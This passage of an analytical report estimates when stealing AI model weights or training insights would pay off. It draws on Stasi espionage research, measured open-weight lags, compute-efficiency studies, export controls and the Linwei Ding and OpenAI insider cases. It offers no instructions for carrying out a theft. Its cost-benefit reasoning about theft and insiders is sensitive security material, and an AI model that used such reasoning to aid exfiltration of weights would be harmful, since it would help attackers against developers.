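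Stasi staff had tagged each item with keywords, which allowed the two economists to assign 151,627 items to one or more of 16 industrial sectors. For each sector they estimated total factor productivity, which is the part of output that the amounts of labour and capital do not explain. They then asked whether the gap between West and East narrowed in the three years after a sector had received a lot of stolen information. In simplified form, their equation is

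change in gap = ρ × stolen items per million euros of output + η × difference in patenting − θ × initial gap + sector effects + year effects

where the gap is the logarithm of West German productivity divided by East German productivity. The sector effects absorb lasting differences between sectors, and the year effects absorb anything that hit all sectors at once. A negative ρ means that stolen information helped East Germany to catch up or to fall behind more slowly.

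The working paper's preferred estimate (ρ = −0.049) implies that each extra item of information per million euros of output lowered the ratio of West to East German productivity by about 5% over three years. A typical difference between sectors or periods (one standard deviation) was 1.4 items per million euros, enough to lower the ratio by about 7% (1.4 × 0.049 ≈ 0.069).

The Stasi might have sent its spies to sectors in which East Germany was about to catch up anyway. To address this, Glitz and Meyersson looked separately at information from informants who were already active in 1970, whose positions could not reflect later plans. They also used the loss of information when productive informants stopped reporting. Both methods gave larger effects (−0.066 and −0.121) than the main estimate, though the differences were not statistically significant. Glitz and Meyersson then tested whether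 the stolen information predicted productivity in 18 other developed countries, which never saw it. It did not predict a significant narrowing of the gap with West Germany in any of them. The causal claim is therefore fairly solid for a study of secret activity.

The total effect is less certain. The published article concludes that the ratio of East to West German productivity would have been 13.3% lower at the end of the Cold War without the spying. The American Economic Association's *Stealing trade secrets* (2020) expresses the same result as productivity about 15% higher than it would otherwise have been (1 / 0.867 ≈ 1.15). The working paper estimated only about 6%, so the size of the effect depends a good deal on how it is calculated. On the working paper's figures, West German productivity was still nearly three times East German productivity in 1989.

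Even the smaller estimate implies that the programme was very profitable. It corresponds to about €4.6 billion a year in 1988, and the published estimate to roughly €10 billion. The last head of the foreign intelligence service said its annual operating budget at the end of the 1980s was 17.5 million East German marks and 13.5 million West German marks. Glitz and Meyersson advise caution about these budget figures, but the actual costs would have to be at least a hundred times higher to change the conclusion.

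#### Who gained most from stolen information

The effect was much stronger in sectors where East Germany was already close to the West. Glitz and Meyersson divided their observations into four equal groups by the initial productivity gap:

| Initial gap with West Germany | Estimated ρ |
|---|---|
| Smallest | −0.388 |
| Second smallest | −0.128 |
| Second largest | −0.065 |
| Largest | −0.032 (not distinguishable from zero) |

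One explanation for the larger returns to espionage near the frontier is that engineers there could use the information, while those far behind lacked the skills and equipment. Research on ordinary R&D has found the opposite pattern, with larger returns further from the frontier.

This matters for the formula, which treats the lag L and the usable share u as independent. In the previous section's invented example, a follower with a u of 0.5 gains $115 million from theft if its lag is six months and $565 million if its lag is twelve. If the follower with the twelve-month lag could use only a tenth of the capability, its gain would be 0.3 × 0.1 × $500 million × 9 − $110 million = $25 million. A follower that is moderately behind may therefore have the most to gain.

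Most of what the Stasi collected was of little use. Its evaluators began grading incoming items in 1980 and rated only 2.8% of the graded items "very valuable". Those few items account for most of the measured benefit. Items with a low grade also had a sizeable effect, but the large middle group had no detectable effect. The number of stolen documents is therefore a bad measure of what a thief has gained.

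Theft also displaced research. A one-standard-deviation increase in stolen information reduced later East German patenting by about half its average level. The Stasi counted the savings on research as a success and put them at about 75 million marks. The historian Kristie Macrakis judged the programme ultimately a failure, because East Germany devoted large resources to stealing technology while neglecting its own innovation, and because secrecy conflicts with science. Glitz and Meyersson confirm the harm to research but find that the gains outweighed it.

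Electronics is the sector most like AI, because it changed quickly and the Stasi made it a priority. About two thirds of the intelligence items that Glitz and Meyersson could assign to a sector were about electronics. West Germany's lead in the sector still grew. Its productivity was 376% higher than East Germany's in 1972 and 416% higher in 1989. Glitz and Meyersson estimate that the 1989 figure would have been 562% without espionage.

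An embargo kept East Germany from buying much Western technology, and the country had few lawful ways to learn about it. Theft might add less for those trailing in AI, who can read published papers, download open-weight models and hire people. The study only weakly supports this, because stolen information helped sectors that imported relatively freely about as much as those that did not.

### What copying costs without spies

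The gain from theft depends on what lawful imitation would have cost. In 1981 the economist Mansfield and two co-authors reported on 48 new products from the chemical, drug, electronics and machinery industries. They compared what the innovator had spent to develop and launch each product with what an imitator spent, or would have had to spend, to bring out a similar one. On average, imitation cost about 65% as much as innovation and took about 70% as long. In about one case in seven, imitation cost at least as much as innovation. Patents gave modest protection. Competitors imitated 60% of the successful patented products within four years, and in electronics a patent raised the cost of imitation by only about 7%.

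On these figures, if a leader spent $300 million on a product, the average lawful imitator would spend about $195 million, so theft could save it at most $195 million. Much of that money goes on things that stolen documents do not replace, such as factories, tooling and marketing. A stolen AI model, by contrast, needs no factory of its own, and a few people can put it to use.

Mansfield also surveyed 100 American firms on how fast their information reached rivals. The results, published in 1985, showed that rivals typically knew of a decision to develop a new product or process within 12 to 18 months, and knew in some detail how a new product worked within about a year. They learned from employees who changed jobs, from suppliers and customers, at professional meetings and by taking products apart. Most of these channels are legal. A spy who reports a decision on the day a firm makes it therefore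 gives the rival at most a year or so of extra warning. That was little in an industry where a new plant took five years to build. In AI, a year covers several generations of models, so early warning would be more useful unless secrets also leak faster, which a survey from about forty years ago cannot establish.

### Why stolen designs may not be enough

Gilli and Gilli (2019) argue in *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* that countries behind the leader no longer have an advantage in developing advanced weapons. An older view in international relations holds that these countries save the cost of research, avoid the leader's mistakes and can spend the savings on improvements. According to Gilli and Gilli, imitators benefit only if they can easily acquire the industry and skills to use a foreign design, and if the leader's know-how spreads. They think both conditions have become much harder to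 meet because weapons have become so complex.

A combat aircraft had hundreds of components in the 1930s, tens of thousands in the 1950s and about 300,000 in the 2010s. These parts have to work together, and the number of pairs that could in principle conflict rises from about 45,000 among 300 parts to about 45 billion among 300,000. Most pairs never interact, but the arithmetic shows why integration work grows faster than the number of parts. Software also grew, from 1,000 lines of code in the F-4 fighter of 1958 to 1.7 million in the F-22 of 2006. Engineers learn to make such a system work over many years of design and production. Much of what they know is tacit or lies in how their organisation works, so stolen files would not contain it.

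Gilli and Gilli test the argument on two cases. Despite serious obstacles, Imperial Germany quickly matched the Dreadnought, the British battleship that made earlier ones obsolete. China struggled for decades to match the American F-22 fighter, although it had globalised supply chains and used cyber-espionage more than any other country. They also describe Japan, whose navy consisted mostly of British-built ships in 1905. By 1912–13 it was commissioning two battleships that were faster and heavier than their British counterparts. In an article for The Washington Post, they conclude that military technologies are "not plug-and-play", because a country must build an advanced industrial and scientific base before it can apply what it steals.

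Gilli and Gilli's argument rests on two main cases, so other explanations are possible. In *China's Rise and Modern Military Technology* (2019), published in The Diplomat, they recount an objection from their critic Robert Farley, who argued that the Dreadnought combined existing technologies in a new way, whereas stealth depended on cutting-edge research. If he is right, Germany may have had an easier task because of the kind of innovation it copied, regardless of how complexity changed over the following century. Horowitz, Pasandideh and colleagues continued the dispute in *Correspondence* (2019), published in *International Security*, where the original article had appeared. Michael Horowitz had earlier written that specific military technologies are not difficult to copy, one of the claims that Gilli and Gilli dispute.

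Technical difficulties can also be overcome with time. China struggled for years to build the WS-15, an engine for its stealth fighters, because it could not make blades that withstood the heat. The National Interest's *China Has An F-35 Fighter Problem It Might Never Solve* reports that Chinese materials science eventually caught up and the engine went into production, though radar-absorbing coatings remain an obstacle. Complexity lengthens the delay between stealing a design and having a working weapon, and how much that delay matters depends on how quickly the leader develops something better.

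### How far the comparison holds for AI

The complexity argument is weakest for model weights. Someone who steals an aircraft design still has to build the aircraft, but stolen weights are the finished product. The developer's engineers have already solved the integration problems, and anyone with the file can copy it exactly. The thief can also check within hours whether the model works, whereas Soviet physicists needed time to verify the reports they received. For a thief with the chips and a few competent engineers, d could be weeks.

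Gilli and Gilli's argument largely applies again when the thief wants to build the next model, because that takes know-how that the weights mostly do not reveal. A thief who relies on stolen weights would have to steal again with each generation. East German electronics firms relied on theft in a similar way, and they fell further behind.

Chips and skilled staff are the nearest equivalents of uranium and factories. A shortage of chips would delay the use of a stolen training method, much as the shortage of plutonium delayed the use of the bomb design, but stolen weights can run on a modest number of chips. Chinese laboratories have less computing power than the leading American ones, so the shortage would hinder them most when they try to use stolen methods at full scale. A state cannot easily end the shortage through espionage, because chip-making is one of the technologies that best fit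 the complexity argument, as the case of ASML suggests.

Gilli and Gilli cite scholars who expected computer and software capabilities to spread quickly because they need little capital or industrial capacity. Frontier AI is software, but training it takes a great deal of both. It is still far simpler than a fighter aircraft by the crude measure of lines of code, with tens of thousands in a complete training pipeline and 1.7 million in the F-22. A thief can also copy the code exactly. A competent rival might get it working in much less time than China has needed for its stealth fighters. But the rival would have to adapt the code to its own chips and data, and could be sure a method worked at scale only after paying for a large experiment.

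The East German results probably apply better to insights than to weights. A few items produced most of the benefit, and the recipients who gained most were already close to the leader. Engineers at a laboratory a few months behind can recognise the one message that explains why a training run succeeded, whereas a distant follower may not see its importance or be able to act on it. Expertise matters less with weights, because the most valuable item is easy to identify.

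## Measurements of how fast rivals catch up without stealing

The lag L is the only input to the formula for the gain from theft that several organisations measure regularly. Most compare the best open-weight model with the best closed one, whose weights the developer keeps private. Their figures are a good guide to L for a taker who would otherwise wait for a free download. A rival with its own large research programme may catch up sooner.

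### How researchers compute a lag

A simple definition comes from yaroslavvb (2026), in *How far behind is open-source AI?*:

lag = D − T

An open-weight model's lag is the time between the date a closed model first scored at least as high and the date the open-weight model came out. GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored 51 in June 2026 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines several difficult tests. GPT-5.4 had reached that level 3.4 months earlier. But the best closed model at the time, Claude Fable 5, scored 60, so an open-weight model can lag by only a few months and still be considerably less capable than the best closed model.

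An open-weight model's lag behind proprietary models is shortest on the day it comes out. The engineer Sebastian Raschka tracks open-weight models on one fixed version of an index, so that changes to the tests do not distort comparisons over time. HeadTopics' *中国企業主導のオープンソースAI、プロプライエタリ型と性能差は？*, a news summary in Japanese, reports that most of the lags he found at release were between two and six months. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro matched Claude Fable 5.1 64 days after Fable 5.1 came out. By 3 December 2026 Kimi K3.1 Pro was still the best open-weight model, and its lag had grown to 93 days. By this measure, someone who considered stealing Fable 5.1 on its release day could have downloaded an equivalent about two months later. If a stolen model took three months to put to use, as in the invented example used earlier, the theft would have gained no time.

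Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, averages the lag over time instead. Its Capabilities Index (ECI) combines scores from many benchmarks into one number. For each day in a period, Epoch takes the best open-weight model available and counts back to the latest date on which the best closed model was not significantly better. In its first estimate, the lag averaged three months between January 2023 and October 2025. In a later estimate, it averaged four months between January and late May 2026.

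"Not significantly better" is a lenient standard. Because the scores are uncertain, Epoch recalculates them many times from random resamples of the benchmark results, and counts an open-weight model as having caught up if it beats the closed one in at least 5% of the resamples. If the open model's best estimate had to be higher than the closed model's, the average lag for 2026 would be six months. The average difference in score was 8 points, about the same as between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart. The choice of rule matters more than the change from three months to four, which is only weak evidence that followers are falling further behind.

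### Why public tests may understate the lag

Epoch gives two reasons to think its estimate is too low. Open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks than on public ones, plausibly because their developers work harder to raise public scores. Leading closed laboratories also hold back some of their best models, so a public index cannot include them.

*How far behind are open models* estimates that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two. Some of that difference may be an artefact of where private tests are run. Testers may send their questions to outside hosting companies that promise not to keep data, and an open-weight model can perform worse there than on its developer's own service.

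Tests by the American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) also found a longer lag. They put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the leading American models, close to the level of GPT-5, according to The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race*. DeepSeek claimed a lag of three to six months, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026). Both CAISI and DeepSeek had an interest in the answer. CAISI also said the gap between the United States and China was widening, but The Decoder points out that an independent index shows it holding fairly steady.

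The lag also depends on the task. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated in mid-2026 that open-weight models were four to seven months behind in hacking ability. Its tests of models from 2025 had shown a lag of six to ten months. The four-month estimate came from 70 short tasks, at which AISI gave each model five attempts. GLM-5.2 did about as well on these as Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. The seven-month estimate came from simulated networks that a model has to attack from start to finish. One of these attacks has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI regards the network results as weaker evidence because it has fewer of them.

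AISI warned that its result did not predict whether open-weight models would soon match the large jumps in hacking ability that two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, had made in April 2026. Later tests suggest that such jumps are harder to match. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that AISI and CAISI found Moonshot's Kimi K3 well behind on the hardest attacks, though ahead of GLM-5.2. In August, Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on a benchmark for finding known vulnerabilities. But a single benchmark can easily overstate how far a follower has caught up, and Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind in October on a broader index of hacking ability.

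These estimates differ enough that theft would be profitable under some but not others. The table applies several of them to the invented example, in which each month of head start is worth $75 million on average and the costs and expected penalty total $110 million.

| Estimate | Lag | Gain from theft in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, January 2023 to October 2025 | 3 months | −$110 million |
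| Epoch AI, January to May 2026 | 4 months | −$35 million |
| The same period, stricter rule | 6 months | +$115 million |
| AISI, upper end for hacking | 7 months | +$190 million |
| CAISI, DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8 months | +$265 million |

A potential thief who trusts public benchmarks might therefore decide against a theft that would seem worthwhile based on private tests. For a state that wants a model for hacking, the relevant lag is in hacking ability, which seems to be longer than the lag in general ability.

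### Catching up with a tenth of the computing power

The measured lags are surprisingly short given how much less most followers spend. In Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Anson Ho notes that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai combined, and that OpenAI spent even more. Estimates for single models show a similar ratio. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026, scored 148.2 on Epoch's index, while GPT-5, released less than six months earlier, scored 150.0. By Epoch's figures, training Kimi K2.5 took about an eleventh as much computing as training GPT-5, though the estimate for GPT-5 is speculative.

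General progress in training methods explains only a small part of that saving. If the computing needed for a fixed capability falls threefold a year, it falls by a factor of about 1.7 in six months. That leaves a factor of six to seven for other causes, which could include Moonshot's own techniques, what it learned from other laboratories, and benchmark scores that overstate its model's capability.

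Ho asks whether a developer with a tenth of the leaders' computing power can make up the difference. He argues that an efficiency gain helps it compete only if the leaders benefit less, because a gain that helps everyone equally leaves the tenfold gap unchanged.

A follower could gain such an advantage through its own research. DeepSeek, for example, devised new methods that save memory and simplify reinforcement learning. Developers short of computing power also have a reason to try risky ideas that might save a lot of it, whereas a leader with a huge training run has more to lose if an untested method fails. But researchers need computing power to find out which ideas work at scale, and some of the best ideas, such as the transformer, save proportionally more in larger runs. Ho also observes that OpenAI and Google, which both have plenty of computing power, developed many of the most notable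 innovations, including reasoning models. He therefore thinks the leaders are more likely to innovate faster.

#### What followers learn from others

Followers can also learn from leaders without stealing, through public information, gossip and people who change jobs. Economists call such gains spillovers. Ho's best-documented case is AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins. Within seven months, a small academic team built a similar program, RoseTTAFold. The team knew the general outline of the design, but not the exact architecture or the training innovations, which DeepMind published on the same day that RoseTTAFold appeared. By Ho's reading of the published charts, RoseTTAFold scored 80.3% on a standard measure of accuracy, against 90.2% for AlphaFold 2. RoseTTAFold may have used about half as much computing. The remaining gap of about ten points might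 still have given a rival some reason to steal.

Reasoning models spread in a similar way. Several laboratories released their own within months of OpenAI's first, o1, and Ho has heard that Anthropic reproduced the method in about two weeks. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* puts the first really capable open-weight reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1, four months after OpenAI's preview of o1. It also found that open-weight developers needed more than a year to match GPT-4. An average lag of four months can therefore include much longer lags for particular advances, and a thief who could tell which advances would spread slowly would target those.

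Ho doubts that spillovers make up for a tenfold gap in computing power. A follower that learned everything about a new model on its release day would still need perhaps three months for a training run, during which the leader would move on. Leaders also learn from others by reading academic papers, studying open-weight models and hiring from smaller laboratories. To gauge the size of spillovers, Ho cites research on ordinary firms, in which a 10% increase in R&D by others working on similar technology raised a firm's market value by 2–3%, though he admits that market value is a loose stand-in for AI capability. He thinks distillation helps more, perhaps reducing the computing needed several-fold, but probably not tenfold.

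He concludes that such developers probably cannot compete at the frontier. Even if he is right, they may still follow it some months behind. Ho expects the gap between American and Chinese developers not to narrow much in the next two or three years. If so, theft will keep some value as a way to save time.

### Whether the leaders have valuable secrets

Lags of the same length can have different causes. If followers are behind mainly because they have fewer chips, stealing the leaders' techniques will help them less than if they are behind because the leaders know something they do not.

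Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, tried to separate the two. They collected 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025, with the computing used to train each model and its score on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. They then estimated the equation

ln(score / (1 − score)) = constant + b × log₁₀(training computing) + period effect + developer effect + remainder

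The period effect captures progress that all developers share. The developer effect captures how well a firm's models do given their date and training computing, which is the economists' measure of "secret sauce". To express it as a multiple of computing, they calculate

computing factor = 10^(developer effect / b)

Microsoft's models scored as if their training had used about 60 times as much computing as the training of small developers' models, which are the baseline. This factor follows from a b of 0.789 and an effect of 1.407 for Microsoft. DeepSeek's factor was only 2.3. The largest difference between developers was 61-fold.

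#### What the 61-fold difference means for a thief

A 61-fold difference would be very valuable to a thief who could take it, but much of it may not come from techniques. The developer effect also includes good data, skilled engineering and the use of larger "teacher" models to train smaller ones. The calculation includes only the computing used to train the smaller model, so some of the measured efficiency may come from computing that went into the teacher.

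The evidence is also weakest for the laboratories that a thief would most want to steal from. The estimated effects for OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI correspond to factors of roughly 9 to 13, but are too uncertain to be statistically distinguishable from zero. Microsoft and Nvidia had the largest effects and stood out for efficient small models.

Scale mattered much more than secrets at the frontier. Mertens and colleagues attribute to computing 77% of the performance of the best model in their first period and 88% of the performance of GPT-4.5, the best in their last. Training computing for the top models rose nearly 5,000-fold between those periods, while shared progress was equivalent to a 7.5-fold increase in computing. The difference in developer effects between the two models was equivalent to a little more than a doubling of computing. A follower with a tenth of the leaders' computing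 that gained that much from a stolen technique would still have been several times behind.

Models from the same developer also varied widely in how efficiently they used compute. After controlling for date and amount of compute, models at the 90th percentile were 41 times more efficient than those at the 10th. Developers evidently cannot repeat their best results at will even though they know all their own methods, so a thief who copied those methods might not be able to either.

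The study's main results leave out reasoning models because the economists had no data on the computing these models use while answering. When the ten excluded models were included, frontier progress appeared to depend less on scale, though scale remained the largest factor. The most valuable secret of recent years concerned reasoning, so the main results probably understate how valuable secrets can be.

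#### The view that secrets are few

In *How useful is the information you get from working inside an AI company?*, an essay for the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, Buck argues that laboratories have few important secrets. He guesses that access to one company's private information would be as useful to him as learning now what he would otherwise learn over the next 2.5 months. The median answer from staff he asked at AI companies was similar. But he was estimating how much the information would help him make AI safer, not how much a rival would gain from it. Details of data preparation or chip scheduling might be useless for safety work but very useful to a competitor.

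His main argument about techniques is that open-weight models are not far behind, despite having less computing power and worse data. He concedes in a footnote that distillation has probably helped them substantially, so the capability gap understates how far behind their methods are. A developer that learns from the leaders' outputs can get good scores without knowing how the leaders trained their models.

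Buck also describes two secrets that were clearly important. Staff at OpenAI and Anthropic knew the Chinchilla scaling laws before Google DeepMind published them. These laws describe how to divide computing power between a larger model and more training data. OpenAI also kept its work on reasoning secret for about ten months before it released o1. A thief who took that method in November 2023 would have had it 14 months before DeepSeek-R1 appeared, although R1 came only four months after the preview of o1.

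The regression and the essay are compatible if most secrets are worth little and a few are worth a great deal, as with Stasi intelligence, where a small share produced most of the benefit. A thief who could look inside a laboratory for only one month would then probably find nothing very important, but staying for years would improve the chances.

### What a stolen insight could save

Most of a developer's spending on research computing goes to experiments, computer-generated training data, basic research and models that are never released, rather than to the final training run that produces the released model. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated the shares for three companies, each over about a year.

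| Company | R&D computing | Share spent on final runs | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $5 billion | 9.6% | about $4.5 billion |
| MiniMax | $141 million | 22.6% | about $109 million |
| Z.ai | $216 million | 12.3% | about $189 million |

The totals for MiniMax and Z.ai come from documents they published when they went public. Denain and Wu estimated the cost of the final runs from the number of operations each model's training required and assumptions about chip speed and price. These estimates are uncertain. A video model accounts for about 40% of MiniMax's estimated total for final runs, and without that family of models the company's share falls to 12.2%.

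The last column is an upper limit on S, the research spending that a theft could save, because even perfect stolen notes would not replace all of this work. In the example, S had to exceed about $367 million for theft to be worthwhile without a head start. MiniMax and Z.ai together spent less than that on all their research computing. A company with OpenAI's budget would save about $450 million by avoiding a tenth of its work outside final runs. The richest laboratories could therefore save the most, but they also have the most to lose if caught.

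A follower that learns what works from the leaders should need fewer experiments and spend a larger share of its research computing on final training runs. MiniMax fits this prediction and Z.ai does not, but Denain and Wu consider three companies too few to settle the question. Both followers still spent most of their research computing on work other than final runs, which suggests that they had a lot to find out even after lawfully imitating the leaders. Some of that information is probably in the leaders' records of failed experiments, which would save a follower money even if they revealed no new techniques.

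### How chip controls affect the incentive

The United States restricts sales of advanced AI chips to China. The restrictions slow Chinese developers' own progress, which lengthens L and makes theft more attractive. But they also limit what a Chinese thief can do with a stolen model, which lowers the usable share u.

Suppose that controls lengthen the lag in the example from six months to nine and halve u from 0.5 to 0.25. The gain from theft becomes

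0.3 × 0.25 × $500 million × (9 − 3) − $110 million = $115 million

which is exactly what it was before. The head start has doubled, but the thief can use only half as much of the capability. If the taker wants the model for a narrow task that needs few chips, u may not fall at all, and the gain rises to $340 million. Chip controls could thus discourage a company that hopes to serve millions of customers while they encourage an intelligence agency.

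Even free models can require a lot of hardware to run. The weights of Kimi K3 take up about 1.56 terabytes, and Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, lists a configuration with 64 or more AI chips for serving the model, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. Mozilla's report describes this as open but not runnable by most who hold it. Such a requirement would stop many criminals but barely hinder a state. It also limits who can use open-weight models as an alternative to theft. The best open-weight model that fits on one server scored 10 points below the top of the index that Mozilla used, so someone with a single server is further behind than the usual lag suggests, and could not run most stolen frontier models either.

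#### How much controls slow invention

Export controls may do less to slow the invention of new techniques. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) lists 36 innovations used in training two open-weight models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and estimates the computing power used to develop each one from the paper that introduced it. About half could have been developed on eight or fewer H100s, an advanced Nvidia chip. The inventors of the transformer used one machine with eight older chips. Barnett concludes that export controls are unlikely to slow rivals' progress in methods.

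This seems to conflict with Ho's view that experiments need a lot of computing power, but the two are partly measuring different things. Barnett counts only the successful experiments in the original papers, which leaves out failed attempts, later tests at full scale and everything closed laboratories keep to themselves. A small team can invent a good method on a few chips, but learning which of a hundred plausible methods still works in a very large model may take thousands more. Among the innovations that used a significant amount of computing power, that amount also grew about 2.5-fold a year, so controls may become more of an obstacle.

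If that is right, followers with few chips most need to know which methods work at scale. A thief who learned this would still need enough chips for one large training run, but far fewer than it would take to repeat all the leader's experiments. Chip controls therefore probably increase the incentive to steal insights more than the incentive to steal weights for commercial use.

The strength of these effects depends on how well the controls work. Ho mentions that Chinese laboratories can smuggle chips or rent them through cloud services, and that China may eventually catch up in making its own. Any of these would both shorten L and raise u, so ending the shortage would not necessarily reduce theft either.

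### More developers, less publication and lawful hiring

As the number of capable developers grows, a technique should stay secret for less time. Suppose each developer has a 10% chance per month of finding a rival's technique independently. With three developers, the chance that at least one finds it in a given month is 1 − 0.9³ ≈ 27%, and the average wait is 3.7 months. With ten, the chance is 65% and the average wait is 1.5 months. The calculation assumes they work independently, and a rediscovery helps other followers only if the finder publishes it or accidentally reveals it. Having more developers also means there are more potential thieves and more places to steal the same technique from.

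Publication is becoming a less dependable way for rivals to catch up. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) already described frontier developers as increasingly reluctant to publish, leaving their advances to spread only through leaks or independent discovery. Some developers have since become more open with their model weights and others less. Baidu gave up its commitment to closed models after DeepSeek-R1 came out, while Alibaba has kept its best models closed since mid-2024, as Ho recounts. Z.ai at first gave only selected security partners access to GLM-5.3, according to Axios, but Epoch was listing it as an open-weight model by October 2026.

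A follower that depends on freely downloadable models would suddenly fall further behind if the few best open-weight developers stopped releasing theirs, even if nobody's research had slowed down. A stolen model would immediately become more valuable to that follower. It could also steal from the developers that had closed their models, and those developers might be easier targets than OpenAI or Anthropic.

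Hiring is the main lawful substitute for stealing insights. Unlike a stolen document, a new employee can explain why a method works and adapt it to different chips. The employee must not hand over a former employer's secrets, but keeps their general skill and judgement. Ho puts the pay of junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic at around $350,000 a year, so the $10 million that the theft costs in the example would pay 28 of them for a year. People with broad knowledge of a leader's methods cost much more, but even a very large salary can be small compared with an expected penalty of $100 million.

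The developers with the strongest reason to steal are the least able to hire researchers away from leading laboratories instead. Junior researchers at DeepSeek earn between $100,000 and $200,000 a year, about half of what the American leaders pay, even after Ho adjusts for differences in prices. Most Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions stay there. Some researchers have left OpenAI for Mistral, a smaller laboratory, but a Chinese firm with few chips can offer them less money and fewer research opportunities. Such a firm may find it easier to pay someone to leak from an American laboratory than to persuade that person to leave it.

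## Recorded cases of insiders and intruders

Paying an employee to leak secrets is usually a crime, so some of the best evidence about insiders comes from criminal cases. Few of these cases involve AI companies. The best documented is the case of Linwei Ding, a Google engineer whom American prosecutors charged in 2024.

### Linwei Ding and Google

Ding joined Google in 2019. According to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, he copied more than 2,000 pages of confidential information between about May 2022 and April 2023 and uploaded them to his personal account on Google's cloud service. Infobae's *Condenan a un exingeniero de Google por robar secretos comerciales* (2026), which draws on Reuters, gives a higher count of about 14,000 pages, of which 105 contained trade secrets. The secrets concerned Google's custom AI chips, its systems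 of graphics processors, a network card, and the software that makes thousands of chips work as one supercomputer. These are used to build the machines that train models. The charges did not involve the weights of any model.

Ding seems to have wanted to run a company. Around June 2022 he was discussing becoming chief technology officer of a Chinese start-up, and by early 2023 he was founding his own, Zhisuan. According to Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup*, a Zhisuan document from November 2023 mentioned experience with Google's platform and included the line "we just need to replicate and upgrade it". Prosecutors said that while Ding was in China promoting the company, an intern used Ding's Google identification card to make it look as though he was in the office. Ding downloaded the files to his own computer less than two weeks before he resigned in December 2023.

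Ding probably gained very little from the theft. His lawyers say Zhisuan is defunct, and at trial they argued there was no evidence that anyone had used the documents commercially. A start-up without thousands of chips can do little with plans for a supercomputer, so u, the share of the stolen item's value that the taker can use, was probably close to zero. The documents may have been more useful for impressing investors. Ding told them he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology.

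In January 2026 a jury took three hours to convict Ding on all 14 counts, seven of economic espionage and seven of trade-secret theft, according to Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026). In August the trial judge, Vince Chhabria, threw out the espionage counts, as Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reports. Those counts required proof that Ding intended or knew that his conduct would benefit the Chinese government. Prosecutors had shown that he applied to a government talent programme in Shanghai and meant to help two state-controlled bodies. But he applied in late 2023, months after the period when he was charged with stealing the secrets, and Chhabria found too little evidence of what he knew or intended during that period. Chhabria described the theft as "ad hoc, disorganized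 and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*.

Chhabria sentenced Ding on 1 September to one day less than a year in prison, followed by two years of supervised release. Ding must also pay about $189,000 in restitution, plus a fine. Mint reports the fine as $25,000, while *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (Miller, 2026) reports it as $2,500. MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft* reports that the Justice Department is appealing against the dismissal of the espionage counts and that Ding is appealing against his conviction.

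In October the State Department sanctioned five Chinese companies over the case: the start-up incubator MiraclePlus, three firms linked to it, and Zhisuan, according to Associated Press' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026). The department says MiraclePlus gave Zhisuan seed money for a stake. MiraclePlus denies investing in Zhisuan and says the sanctions came without warning, as The Straits Times' *US sanctions Chinese venture firm in Google AI secrets case* reports.

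The State Department acted under a law on trade-secret theft that it had not used until February 2026, when it sanctioned a Russian broker of software flaws and two companies, according to King & Spalding's *U.S. Sanctions Foreign Companies and Executive for Brokering Trade Secrets* (2026). The law firm Baker McKenzie explains that those sanctions blocked the targets' American property and generally barred Americans from dealing with them. The department need not convince a jury, and it can punish investors whom an American court could hardly reach. For foreign firms, such sanctions may therefore raise the penalty for exposure (F in the formula) more than any prison sentence for an engineer would.

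### Abdulrahman Alfozan and the recordings at OpenAI

Abdulrahman Alfozan, the engineer accused of hiding a recorder in an OpenAI conference room, has pleaded not guilty and has not yet stood trial. He is a 35-year-old Saudi citizen who joined the company in July 2025. Prosecutors have charged him under a law against intercepting conversations, but not with espionage or stealing trade secrets.

OpenAI found the device on 30 September 2026, about two days after it was installed. The company called it sophisticated and designed to evade detection, according to The Korea Times' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026). The Justice Department described it as a thumb-sized development board with a microphone and a memory card, according to The National's *Saudi man suspected of spying on OpenAI released on bond* (2026). Such a device costs very little compared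 with the budgets in RAND's classes of attacker, but the person installing it needs access to the room.

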